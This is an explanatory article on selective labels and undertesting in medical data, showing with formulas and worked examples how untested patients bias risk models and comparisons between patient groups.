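# Selective labels and undertesting: how unobserved outcomes bias risk predictions and comparisons between groups

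## What are selective labels and undertesting?

Selective labels are outcomes that appear in a dataset only for cases in which an earlier decision revealed them. They are common in medical records, because a hospital mostly learns that a patient has a narrowed coronary artery, a bloodstream infection or a tumour when a clinician orders a test for it. Clinicians do not order tests at random, so a statistical model that predicts disease from hospital records is trained on a sample selected by their past decisions. Undertesting occurs when clinicians test one group less often than another at the same risk of disease, and more of that group's illness can then go unrecorded.

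When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, the clinician takes a history, reads an electrocardiogram, looks at the patient, and decides whether to order coronary angiography, an invasive imaging test that shows narrowing in the arteries of the heart. If the patient has the test, the record holds the symptoms, the electrocardiogram and the test result. If the patient goes home without it, the record holds nothing about the arteries. Patients more often go without the test. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014), a review of the statistics of diagnostic accuracy, describes a study of 487 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain who all had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Only 78 went on to angiography, so it is unknown which of the other 409 had coronary disease.

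### Notation

One letter stands for each part of this story:

- **X**, the features: what the record holds about the patient before the decision, such as age, coded symptoms, laboratory values and the electrocardiogram.
- **A**, the group: sex, race or the hospital the patient attends, for example. With two groups, A is 0 or 1.
- **Z**, the unrecorded information: what the clinician saw or knew that affects both testing and disease but never reached the data. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, give the example of how much pain a patient is in, or how sick the patient looks.
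- **T**, the testing decision: 1 if the patient has the test, 0 if not.
- **Y**, the true disease: 1 if the patient has it, whether or not anyone ever finds out.
- **Ỹ**, the recorded label: what a model actually trains on.

If the test is perfectly accurate, Ỹ equals Y for every tested patient. For untested patients, researchers follow one of two conventions. In tested-only training, they leave the label blank and fit the model only to patients with results. In untested-as-negative labelling, they set the label to zero, as if the patient did not have the disease, and train on everyone. Chang and Wiens (2024) write the label under this second convention as Ỹ = Y × T in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*.

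| Patient | T | Y | Ỹ in tested-only training | Ỹ in untested-as-negative labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, has the disease | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tested, does not have it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untested, has the disease | 0 | 1 | blank | 0 |
| Untested, does not have it | 0 | 0 | blank | 0 |

If an untested patient has the disease, the zero is an error in the training data, and nothing in the record marks it as one. Labelling untested patients zero is still widespread. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) cites models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and infections caught in hospital. It also reports the usual defence, which is fair: a model fitted only to tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of patients who get tested. Guidance for reviewers has begun to address these zeros. *Representational Veracity in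 Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a study makes stronger claims, such as claims about patient subgroups or clinical use, journal editors ask whether its negative labels might reflect missing tests instead of the absence of disease.

Real tests make mistakes, sometimes more in one group than in another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens account for this by redefining T so that T = 1 only when the patient was tested and the result was correct. Their argument then holds without other changes.

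### Undertesting and disparate censorship

Testing can differ between groups in two ways that are easy to confuse, and Chang and colleagues gave each a formal definition. Write P₀ for a probability within group 0 and P₁ for one within group 1. Disparate censorship occurs if

P₀(T = 1) ≠ P₁(T = 1),

that is, if the overall testing rates differ. ("Censorship" is the statistician's word for an outcome that stays out of sight; no one need be suppressing anything.) Undertesting compares patients at equal risk. Let r be a patient's probability of disease given the recorded features. Clinicians undertest group 1 relative to group 0 if

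∫ max(0, P₀(T = 1 | r) − P₁(T = 1 | r)) dr > 0.

The left side adds up, across all risk levels, how far group 1's testing rate falls below the other group's, counting zero wherever group 1 is tested as much or more. Gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, so each group can count as undertested relative to the other, one at low risk and the other at high risk. The integral gives every risk level the same weight regardless of how many patients have that risk, so it can show that a gap exists but not how many tests patients missed.

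A group can be undertested even when both groups are tested at the same rate. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in group 0 and 40 of 100 in group 1 are at high risk. Clinicians test 80% of high-risk patients in group 0 but 45% in group 1, and they test 10% of low-risk patients in both groups. Each group gets exactly 24 tests, so there is no disparate censorship, yet a high-risk patient in group 1 is little more than half as likely to be tested as one in group 0. Disparate censorship can also occur without undertesting. If clinicians tested 80% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients in both groups, group 1 would get 38 tests and group 0 would get 24, but only because group 1 has more high-risk patients.

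Raw testing rates are therefore weak evidence of unfairness in either direction. In MIMIC-IV, a widely used public dataset of hospital admissions, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to get several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. They noted that this does not prove undertesting. Proving it would require comparing patients at equal risk, and risk is hard to establish when so many patients have no test result. Even when a group is undertested, no diagnoses are missed if all the untested patients are healthy.

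"Undertesting" can also mean failing to test high-risk patients, whatever group they belong to. Balachandar and colleagues, citing 2022 work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, list this failure and the testing of low-risk patients among the faults in human decisions that a good risk model could expose. A hospital that tests only half of the high-risk patients in every group undertests in this sense without treating any group worse than another.

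### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

How much harm the missing results cause depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which Alonzo describes for the verification of disease. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on credit scoring, defines them formally, and its definitions apply directly to testing.

**Missing completely at random** means that testing depends on nothing about the patient, so P(T | X, Y) = P(T). This would be true, for example, if a hospital used a random number generator to choose a tenth of arrivals for angiography. The tested patients would then be a representative sample of all patients.

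**Missing at random given the recorded features** means P(T | X, Y) = P(T | X). Despite the name, testing can be far from random. For example, a nurse with no discretion might follow a written protocol based on age and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) that makes patients with high values much more likely to be tested. Tested patients are then sicker on average than untested ones. But the protocol uses only features in X, so among patients with the same X, the tested and the untested have the disease equally often.

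**Missing not at random** means that testing still depends on Y among patients with the same X. In symbols, P(Y | X, T = 1) ≠ P(Y | X, T = 0). For example, a doctor sees two patients with identical records and tests the one who is grey and sweating. Patients who look like that have the disease more often, but the data don't record how they looked. Unrecorded information causes this problem only when it is related to both testing and disease. A fully booked catheterisation laboratory may also keep a patient from being tested without anyone recording why, but this doesn't bias the comparison between tested and untested patients if crowding is unrelated to the state of the patient's arteries.

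Clinicians talk to their patients and examine them, and charts hold only part of what they find, so in most hospitals testing decisions probably depend to some degree on unrecorded information. Analysts cannot tell from the records how large that dependence is. As Balachandar and colleagues observe, without further constraints, all of the untested patients could have the disease, or none of them could. Suppose clinicians test 10% of the patients with a certain set of features, and 30% of those tests come back positive. Then 3% of all such patients are known to have the disease and the status of another 90% is unknown, so the true share lies anywhere between 3% and 93%. An analyst who assumes that results are missing at random given the features will estimate 30%. That assumption may be a good one, but it comes from a view of how clinicians decide whom to test, not from the data.

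### Testing probability and overlap

The testing probability, P(T = 1 | X, A), is the chance that a patient with given characteristics gets the test. Causal inference researchers call it the propensity score. Overlap is the condition that this probability is above zero for every kind of patient. Chang and Wiens state a stricter version, in which the probability must stay at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. Only the lower limit matters for estimating how common a disease is, because if patients of some kind are always tested, all of their results are observed.

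Overlap tends to fail where clinicians use a threshold to decide whom to test, such as whether a patient has certain symptoms. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* introduces the problem with the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen is above a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml. If doctors always followed that rule, results would be missing at random given the recorded features, because the recorded antigen level would determine who had a biopsy. But the biopsies would still reveal nothing about men below the cut-off. An analyst who wants to generalise from tested to untested patients therefore needs overlap as well as a record of the features that determine testing.

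### AUC and calibration

Two measures of a risk model's quality recur throughout this literature. The first, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

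A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the disease occurs. Among 100 patients given a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20 have the disease. The model with the halved risks is poorly calibrated. A hospital that used it to test everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would not test patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%.

An analyst needs patients' true disease status to compute both measures, but under selective labels, that status is known only for tested patients. The analyst can either use only those patients or score the model against Ỹ, including its false zeros.

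### How the problem got its name

Several fields encountered the problem separately. In medicine, Ransohoff and Feinstein asked in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978) why so many diagnostic tests had proved valueless after an optimistic introduction. Part of their answer was that investigators had not established the true diagnosis independently of the test under study. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes treated the problem as one of missing data and proposed a correction. The term "verification bias" dates from their paper. The chest-pain study shows how the bias arises, since 62.5% of patients with a positive stress echocardiogram went on to angiography, compared with 6.9% of those with a negative one. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification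 bias that the investigators had not recognised, and another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. The pattern still appears in recent work such as *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (2026), a study of hospital patients in which 71% of those with a positive stool test had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative one.

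Economists encountered the problem when studying wages. *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977 working paper; final version 1979) starts from the fact that wages are observed only for women who have a job. A regression on working women mixes up what determines wages with what determines whether a woman works. For instance, having children can seem to lower wages when it only affects who takes a job. Similarly, in medicine, a feature that only prompts clinicians to test can look like a cause of disease. Heckman also proposed a statistical model to correct for the selection.

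Lenders have the same gap, because they see repayment only from applicants they accept. They use the term "reject inference" for attempts to make use of the rejected applications. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 consumer credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. No one can know how the other 5,780 applicants would have fared. Decades of work have not settled whether reject inference helps. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls its benefits questionable, and *The price of a weak shadow variable* concludes that the German data do not determine the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct.

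The current name, selective labels, came from machine learning. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits it to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their leading example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. They proposed a way to compare algorithms with judges that uses differences between decision-makers. D'Amour had encountered the problem in small loans and describes an asymmetry that also applies to medical tests. If a model would skip a test that a clinician ordered, the result shows who was right. But there is no result to check when the model would order a test that the clinician skipped, and these are the cases in which a model might find disease that clinicians miss.

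Outside medicine, Balachandar and colleagues find selective labels in criminal justice, lending, insurance, hiring, education, tax audits, welfare services, government inspections, recommender systems and wildlife protection. Within medicine, the idea now applies to treatment decisions as well as tests. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable recovery outcome. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) bring together the older medical work and the newer machine-learning work, using the example of emergency patients with suspected heart attacks. All of these patients have an electrocardiogram on file, but the state of their arteries is known only if a clinician chose to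 examine them.

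## How does testing by risk and by group distort the risks a model learns?

A risk model estimates how often an outcome occurs among patients with the same recorded features. Tested-only training and untested-as-negative labelling produce different estimates because they count different outcomes among different patients, and usually neither estimate is the true risk. The explanation below assumes unlimited data, accurate tests and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, so any remaining error comes from the labels. It uses x for one set of recorded features.

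### What tested-only training learns

As Schubert and colleagues point out, a flexible model trained only on tested patients approaches P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1), the share of tested patients with features x who have the disease. How far this is from the true risk, P(Y = 1 | x), depends on whom clinicians test. Among all patients with features x, the fraction who have the disease and get the test is P(Y = 1 | x) × P(T = 1 | x, Y = 1). The fraction who get the test without having the disease is P(Y = 0 | x) × P(T = 1 | x, Y = 0). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of disease among tested patients:

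learned odds = true odds × P(T = 1 | x, Y = 1) / P(T = 1 | x, Y = 0).

(Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so a risk of 10% means odds of 1/9.)

The ratio on the right compares how often clinicians test sick and healthy patients whose records look the same. Clinicians don't know in advance who is sick, so the ratio differs from 1 only if testing depends on something related to the disease but missing from x. If clinicians read unrecorded signs well, they test the sick more often than the healthy, and the model overestimates risk. The overall amount of testing doesn't affect the ratio, which would stay the same if a hospital halved every patient's chance of a test. But the ratio can vary with x, and if it varies enough, the model can rank patients in the wrong order.

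### What untested-as-negative labelling learns

Under this convention a patient counts as positive only by having the disease and getting the test, so

learned risk = true risk × P(T = 1 | x, Y = 1).

The multiplier is the share of sick patients whom clinicians test. It can't exceed 1, so the model never overestimates risk. Here, if the hospital halves everyone's chance of a test, the learned risk halves too. The error doesn't depend on clinicians using unrecorded information. If they use only the recorded features, the multiplier is the testing probability, and the model still underestimates risk wherever that probability is below 1.

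The same multiplier appears in research on data in which some positive cases are labeled and all other cases are unlabeled. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey this field in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* and call the multiplier the propensity score. The testing probability has the same name, but it covers sick and healthy patients together, while the multiplier covers only sick patients. The two are equal only when clinicians test sick and healthy patients with the same record equally often.

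If clinicians test sicker patients more often, the true risk lies between the two estimates, which gives an analyst a useful range even if they trust neither estimate. In the earlier example, 10% of patients were tested and 30% of tests were positive. Assuming that untested patients are no sicker than tested patients with the same record narrows the possible range from 3–93% to 3–30%.

### Two groups with the same risk

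Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, all with the same recorded features. In both groups, 20% of patients show a sign that clinicians can see but don't record. The risk of disease is 30% with the sign and 5% without it, so the true risk in each group is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Clinicians test 90% of the patients in A who have the sign and 40% of the rest. In B, they test 60% of those with the sign and 10% of the rest.

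| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Tests on patients with the sign | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Tests on patients without the sign | 320 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Positive results | 54 + 16 = 70 | 36 + 4 = 40 |
| Risk learned by tested-only training | 70/500 = 14% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Risk learned with untested-as-negative labels | 70/1,000 = 7% | 40/1,000 = 4% |
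| Cases missed | 30 | 60 |

The formulas give the same numbers. In A, clinicians test 70 of the 100 sick patients and 430 of the 900 healthy ones, so the testing rate is about 1.47 times as high for the sick. This raises the odds of disease from 1/9 among all patients to 70/430 among those tested, a risk of 14%. In B, they test 40 of the sick and 160 of the healthy, so the ratio is 2.25 and the odds rise to 1/4, a risk of 20%. If untested patients are labeled negative, the true risk is instead multiplied by 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B.

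Although the two groups are equally sick, a model trained only on tested patients therefore makes B look sicker, while a model that counts untested patients as healthy makes A look sicker. B's risk looks high among tested patients because clinicians mostly test B's patients when they see the sign. 60% of B's tested patients have it, compared with 36% of A's and 20% of patients overall. Among untested patients, for whom a new tool might matter most, the true risk is 6% in A and 7.5% in B, but the model trained only on tested patients would assign them 14% and 20%.

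The false zeros are also hard to notice, because when a disease is uncommon, a small share of wrong labels among the assumed negatives can include most of the cases. Of the 800 untested patients in B, 740 are healthy, so 92.5% of the assumed negatives are correct. But the other 60 are more than half of B's cases, and counting them as healthy lowers the learned risk from 10% to 4%.

### Do the two practices always err in opposite directions?

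*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves a general version of this result using a model of police searches. In it, an officer searches a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband, judged partly on unrecorded behaviour, exceeds a threshold. A biased officer applies a lower threshold to Black pedestrians. As that threshold falls, the officer searches more Black pedestrians who seem less likely to carry contraband, so a risk model trained only on searches learns a lower risk for Black pedestrians. If the risk model instead counts everyone the officer did not search as carrying nothing, the risk it learns for Black pedestrians rises as the threshold falls.

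Undertesting is the opposite case, because clinicians require stronger grounds for suspicion before testing the undertested group. Rambachan and Roth illustrate this with a hiring manager who sets a higher threshold for Black applicants. The manager hires fewer of them, but those hired are stronger in ways that the record doesn't show, so a model trained on employees predicts higher productivity for Black applicants. The proof splits the average outcome among selected people into the true average for everyone with the same recorded features and an extra amount due to unrecorded information. Raising the threshold increases the extra amount but doesn't change the true average.

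They also simulated this with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as unrecorded and deleted searches below a threshold that they varied by race. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, fewer of them fell in the top half of predicted risk when the model learned only from the remaining searches, but more did when it counted people without a search as carrying nothing.

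The theorem assumes that decision-makers judge risk equally well in both groups and differ only in the threshold they apply to each. Rambachan and Roth show that the result still holds with some random noise in these judgements, but they note that discrimination through stereotypes, or through noisier judgements about one group, might lead to different conclusions. The conclusion does change in the example if clinicians still test 200 patients in B but overlook the sign, perhaps because they know these patients less well. They then test 20% of patients whether or not they have the sign, and find 12 cases among those with it and 8 among the rest. Tested-only training gives B a risk of 20/200 = 10%, which is correct, and untested-as-negative labelling gives 2%. Both practices now make A look sicker than B, and clinicians miss 80 of B's 100 cases.

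When a model is trained only on tested patients, the direction of the error between groups therefore depends on how closely testing follows unrecorded signs in each group, and can't be inferred from a low testing rate alone. Labelling untested patients as negative has a more predictable effect. At equal true risk, it always gives the lower estimate to the group in which clinicians test a smaller share of sick patients.

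### When is tested-only training right?

If the ratio in the odds formula is 1 for every x, tested-only training learns the true risk. Chang and Wiens express this in causal terms: testing a patient reveals the patient's outcome, so when testing depends only on what the model can see, the disease rate among tested patients is the rate that would appear if clinicians tested everyone with the same features. This requires three conditions:

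- Clinicians use no unrecorded information that is related to the disease.
- There is overlap, so that some patients of every kind get the test.
- The model is flexible enough to represent how risk varies with the features.

The third condition matters more here than in ordinary prediction. A model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, will be wrong for some patients. Training makes it most accurate for the kinds of patients clinicians test often, so its errors fall mainly on the kinds they seldom test.

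Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee applies only with unlimited data. Suppose that clinicians test one in 500 patients with mild symptoms, and that 1,000 such patients arrive in a year. Overlap holds, but the hospital gets only two results. If the true risk is 5%, there is a 90% chance that both are negative, and the model's estimate rests almost entirely on extrapolation from sicker patients. Chang and Wiens call such gaps "holes" in the training data, and note that threshold-like testing rules create them. If clinicians apply different thresholds to different groups, the holes also fall in different places for each group. Weighting the few tested patients more heavily doesn't fill a hole, because the estimate then depends on a handful of results.

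Chang and Wiens used simulations with 20,000 training patients to measure how limited data affects a model trained only on tested patients. Testing depended only on group and recorded features, and disease only on the features, so tested-only training would have learned the correct risks with unlimited data. In one setting, clinicians tested a quarter of patients, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to be tested. Across many simulated relationships between features and disease, tested-only training had a median AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were labelled negative, but its AUC fell as low as 0.623. Chang and Wiens also propose a method that learns from untested patients as well. Its AUC never fell below 0.768 across the same relationships, so the disease was learnable even where tested-only training did badly.

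Chang and Wiens then turned to sepsis in 5,301 intensive care patients. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, a test that looks for microbes in the blood, so they treated the recorded diagnoses as the truth and hid some of them according to simulated testing rules. In the setting they highlight, a model trained on all the diagnoses had a median AUC of only 0.633. Their method reached 0.620, while existing methods, including training only on tested patients, reached 0.593 at most. They suggest that extrapolating from tested to untested patients was harder in this task than in the purely simulated ones.

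### Why researchers label untested patients negative

Definitions of sepsis used in research often count untested patients as not having the disease. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (2016) classes patients as non-septic unless they had a culture ordered, received a dose of antibiotics and had worsening organ function. The version of the database used for that model also under-reported negative cultures, which makes it hard to distinguish patients who tested negative from those who were never tested.

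Current evaluations use similar labels. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, that 731 hospitals were using as of August 2025. The study counted a case of sepsis only if the patient had a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and worsening organ function. By this standard, 7,401 of 227,091 hospital encounters involved sepsis.

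These labels include a clinician's suspicion of infection and don't require a positive culture, so predicting them is close to predicting what clinicians will do. Rambachan and Roth show that a model trained directly on the human decision also inherits bias in that decision. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (2025) tightens the definition by requiring antibiotics on four of seven consecutive days, which reduces false positives from routine cultures. The stricter definition still misses patients whose infection nobody suspected.

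Using antibiotic treatment as evidence of infection can identify some positive cases without a culture order. *Machine learning-based clinical decision support for infection risk prediction* (2023) identified 36,782 patients with hospital-acquired infections by combining diagnosis codes with either culture orders or antibiotic treatment. The antibiotic criterion added 10,183 of them, more than a quarter. This criterion still depends on a clinician suspecting and treating an infection.

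The usual defence of this labelling is that a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to untested ones. This defence is especially strong in sepsis, because the Epic model scores every emergency and hospitalised patient every 15 minutes to warn of sepsis early, ideally before a clinician suspects it. Reading every chart to establish who was really ill would be better, but Chang and colleagues note that the cost can be prohibitive in a large database. Bekker and Davis say that the assumption behind these labels obviously doesn't hold, but that it is popular because it lets researchers use standard methods for fully labelled data.

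The false zeros don't change the ranking of patients if clinicians test the same share of the sick at every x. Each learned risk is then the true risk multiplied by the same constant, and dividing by that constant recovers the true risks. The ranking also stays the same if that share rises with risk, because the highest risks are then reduced by the smallest proportion. Neither condition holds across groups in the example. If the multiplier of 0.7 applied to all of A's patients, a patient in A with a true risk of 6% would get a learned risk of 4.2% and rank above a patient in B with a true risk of 10%, who would get 4%.

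Dividing by the constant requires knowing it, and Bekker and Davis explain that positive labels alone cannot show whether a disease is rare or rarely labelled. A learned risk of 7% is consistent with a true risk of 7% with every case found, or a true risk of 10% with 70% of cases found. Negative test results in hospital data provide further evidence, but untested-as-negative labelling discards it by giving patients who tested negative the same label as untested patients.

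With selective labels, the outcome is the right one to predict, but many of its values are missing. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes a different problem, which Obermeyer and colleagues identified in 2019. A health programme used predicted cost to stand for health need, and Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The problem there was the choice of outcome, since cost was recorded for everyone.

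### Why removing group from the inputs does not remove the distortion

In the two-group example, hiding group from the model makes the predictions for A and B equal if their recorded features are identical, but the predictions are still wrong. The true risk is 10% for everyone. Tested-only training on the combined data predicts 110/700, or 15.7%, and untested-as-negative labelling predicts 110/2,000, or 5.5%.

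Real records usually contain features that stand in for group. Chang and colleagues point to differences between groups in social circumstances, rates of high blood pressure and use of healthcare, and to datasets that combine several hospitals. Suppose the record includes the patient's home district, which has no effect on the disease or on testing within each group. In district 1, 900 of the 1,000 residents belong to A. In district 2, 900 of the 1,000 belong to B. A model without group as an input can still use district, and it learns the following:

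| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Tests | 470 | 230 |
| Positive results | 67 | 43 |
| Risk learned by tested-only training | 14.3% | 18.7% |
| Risk learned with untested-as-negative labels | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the gap between the groups reappears as a gap between districts. If district identified group perfectly, the whole gap would reappear. Rambachan and Roth make the general point that when group can be inferred perfectly from the other features, a model makes the same predictions whether or not it includes group.

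Dropping group from the inputs can also create a new error. If disease risk differs by group among patients with the same recorded features x, and clinicians test the groups at different rates, then dropping group turns it into unrecorded information. A model trained only on tested patients may have learned the correct risks with group as an input, but it now learns the wrong ones because the mix of groups among tested patients at each x differs from the mix among all patients at that x.

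When other features only partly reveal group, some of the distortion affects people outside the group that clinicians treated differently. The 100 patients from A who live in district 2 get the district's tested-only risk of 18.7%, even though clinicians tested them like everyone else in A. In a case that Rambachan and Roth construct, officers become more biased against Black pedestrians, but the additional people they search have features that are more common among White pedestrians, so the average prediction changes more for White pedestrians than for Black ones.

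## Can a model rank untested patients in the wrong order?

A model can rank untested patients in the wrong order if it learns only from tested patients and clinicians test safe-looking patients for different reasons than ill-looking ones. Training only on tested patients multiplies the odds of disease that a model learns for a given record by the testing rate of sick patients with that record divided by the testing rate of healthy patients with the same record. This ratio can be much larger for reassuring records than for worrying ones. Schubert and colleagues explained how this happens and looked for it in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs).

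### Why a reassuring ECG can look dangerous

Clinicians seldom order angiography for a patient whose ECG looks normal, and when they do, it is usually because something else worries them, such as the patient's pain or colour. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore much sicker than most people with normal ECGs. When the ECG looks worrying, clinicians test many patients for that reason alone, and many of them turn out to be healthy. A model trained only on the ECGs and test results of tested patients therefore learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk.

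Suppose 50,000 patients have a reassuring ECG, and only 5% of them show an alarming sign that clinicians never record. The risk of disease is 30% with the sign and 2% without it, and clinicians test 90% of patients with the sign and 2% of the rest. Another 50,000 patients have a worrying ECG and the same risks and testing rates as group A in the earlier two-group example.

| | Reassuring ECG | Worrying ECG |
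|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1,700/50,000 = 3.4% | 5,000/50,000 = 10% |
| Tests on patients with the sign | 2,250 of 2,500 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Tests on patients without the sign | 950 of 47,500 | 16,000 of 40,000 |
| Positive results | 675 + 19 = 694 | 2,700 + 800 = 3,500 |
| Risk learned by tested-only training | 694/3,200 = 21.7% | 3,500/25,000 = 14% |
| True risk among untested patients | 1,006/46,800 = 2.1% | 1,500/25,000 = 6% |

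The model assigns a higher risk to the patients with reassuring ECGs, who are actually about a third as likely to have the disease. A hospital that used it to choose which untested patients to call back would start with those at lower risk. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because 21.7% is the correct disease rate among tested patients with reassuring ECGs.

In this example, clinicians test sick patients 7.9 times as often as healthy ones if the ECG is reassuring, but only 1.5 times as often if it is worrying. That ratio is 5.4 times as large for reassuring ECGs, while the true odds of disease are 3.2 times as high for worrying ones, so a model trained only on tested patients reverses the order. Labelling untested patients as negative would keep the right order here, with learned risks of 1.4% for reassuring ECGs and 7% for worrying ones, because clinicians find a larger share of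 the sick patients when the ECG is worrying.

### Testing as a collider

Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two or more others affect, and selecting people by its value can create an association between those others. Here the collider is testing, which depends on both the ECG and the unrecorded sign. Among tested patients, those without a worrying ECG are more likely to have the sign than those with one.

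In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) illustrate the effect with gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which they assume to be unrelated. In the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients, rheumatoid arthritis is as common in people with gout as in people without it. But either disease can bring a patient to the rheumatology clinic. Among the 1,427 patients seen there, the risk of rheumatoid arthritis is 0.11 times as high in those with gout as in those without it, so gout looks protective. Joseph Berkson described the same effect in hospital inpatients in 1946.

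Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the people tested were mostly hospital patients with severe disease and healthcare workers, who took tests often because of their exposure. Among those tested, working in healthcare therefore appeared to protect against severe disease, as *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) warned that samples of hospitalised patients, tested people and volunteers could all mislead in this way.

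### When the input reveals only part of the disease

Schubert and colleagues apply this idea to diseases that a model's input can only partly reveal. They split the disease into a visible part, Y_R (R for "recoverable"), and a hidden part, Y_U. A patient has the disease if either part is present. In the simplest case, the probability of visible disease, p_R(x), depends on the input x, while the probability of hidden disease is π for everyone, so the input contains no information about hidden disease in the whole population.

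Let a(x) be the probability that clinicians test a patient who has input x and hidden disease, and b(x) the probability that they test a patient with the same input but no hidden disease. Bayes' rule gives the odds of hidden disease in each population:

among tested patients: π/(1 − π) × a(x)/b(x)

among untested patients: π/(1 − π) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x)).

If hidden disease causes symptoms that prompt testing, a(x) is larger than b(x). Hidden disease is then more common among tested patients than in the population, and less common among untested ones. The excess among tested patients is greatest for reassuring inputs, where clinicians rarely test without another reason, so b(x) is close to zero and a(x)/b(x) can be very large. Clinicians test most patients with alarming inputs anyway, so the ratio stays near 1. Among tested patients, reassuring inputs therefore seem to predict more hidden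 disease than alarming ones.

To find when this reverses the overall ranking, compare a low-risk input x_L with a high-risk input x_H. Assume that no patient has both parts of the disease and that selection for testing doesn't change how the input relates to the visible part. The model ranks the two inputs in the wrong order if

p_U(x_L) − p_U(x_H) > p_R(x_H) − p_R(x_L),

where p_U(x) is the share of tested patients with input x who have hidden disease. In other words, the excess of hidden disease among tested patients with the reassuring input must be larger than the real difference in visible disease.

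### How much selection does it take?

Schubert and colleagues simulated this with an input x between 0 and 1. Among patients without hidden disease, the risk of visible disease rose from 5% at x = 0 to 35% at x = 1. An alarm signal that was not available to the model was present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the rest. Clinicians tested 90% of patients with the signal. For patients without the signal, the probability of testing rose with x from 5% to 90%. The simulation mixed this policy with a coin flip in varying proportions, so that selection strength ranged from 0 (only the coin flip) to 1 (only the policy).

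Selection and hidden disease reversed the ranking of untested patients only in combination. When hidden disease made up 70% of cases, weak selection slightly improved the ranking, because clinicians had already found some of the cases that the input could not reveal. Beyond a selection strength of about 0.4, the AUC among untested patients fell sharply, dropping below 0.5 near a strength of 0.6 and reaching 0.38 at full strength. With selection at full strength, the AUC fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up roughly 35–40% of cases.

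At full strength with 70% hidden disease, the risk among tested patients falls from 75% at x = 0 to 56% at x = 1. Among untested patients, it rises from 14% to 56%. The formulas give these probabilities exactly, so small samples or poor model fitting can't explain the reversal. But the setting is extreme, because about 45% of the simulated patients have the disease and clinicians test 63% of all patients, far more than in most emergency departments.

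A common response to selection is to give more weight to the kinds of tested patients that are rare in the training data. In a version of the simulation with sampled patients, Schubert and colleagues weighted each tested patient by (1 − e)/e, where e is the patient's testing probability, so that the tested sample would resemble the untested population. When they estimated e from the input x alone, the AUC stayed at 0.378 because all patients with the same x got the same weight, which left the share of positives at each x unchanged. When they used the true probabilities, which also depended on the alarm signal, the AUC rose to 0.638. At x = 0, a tested patient with the signal had a weight of 0.11 and one without it had a weight of 19, which corrected the excess of hidden disease. A hospital usually can't do this because it hasn't recorded the signal.

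### Evidence from ECG models

*Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* reports that most published examples of collider bias are hypothetical or simulated, and demonstrates the bias in hospital records where symptoms prompt imaging. The heart study by Schubert and colleagues tests the more specific prediction that the ranking is reversed.

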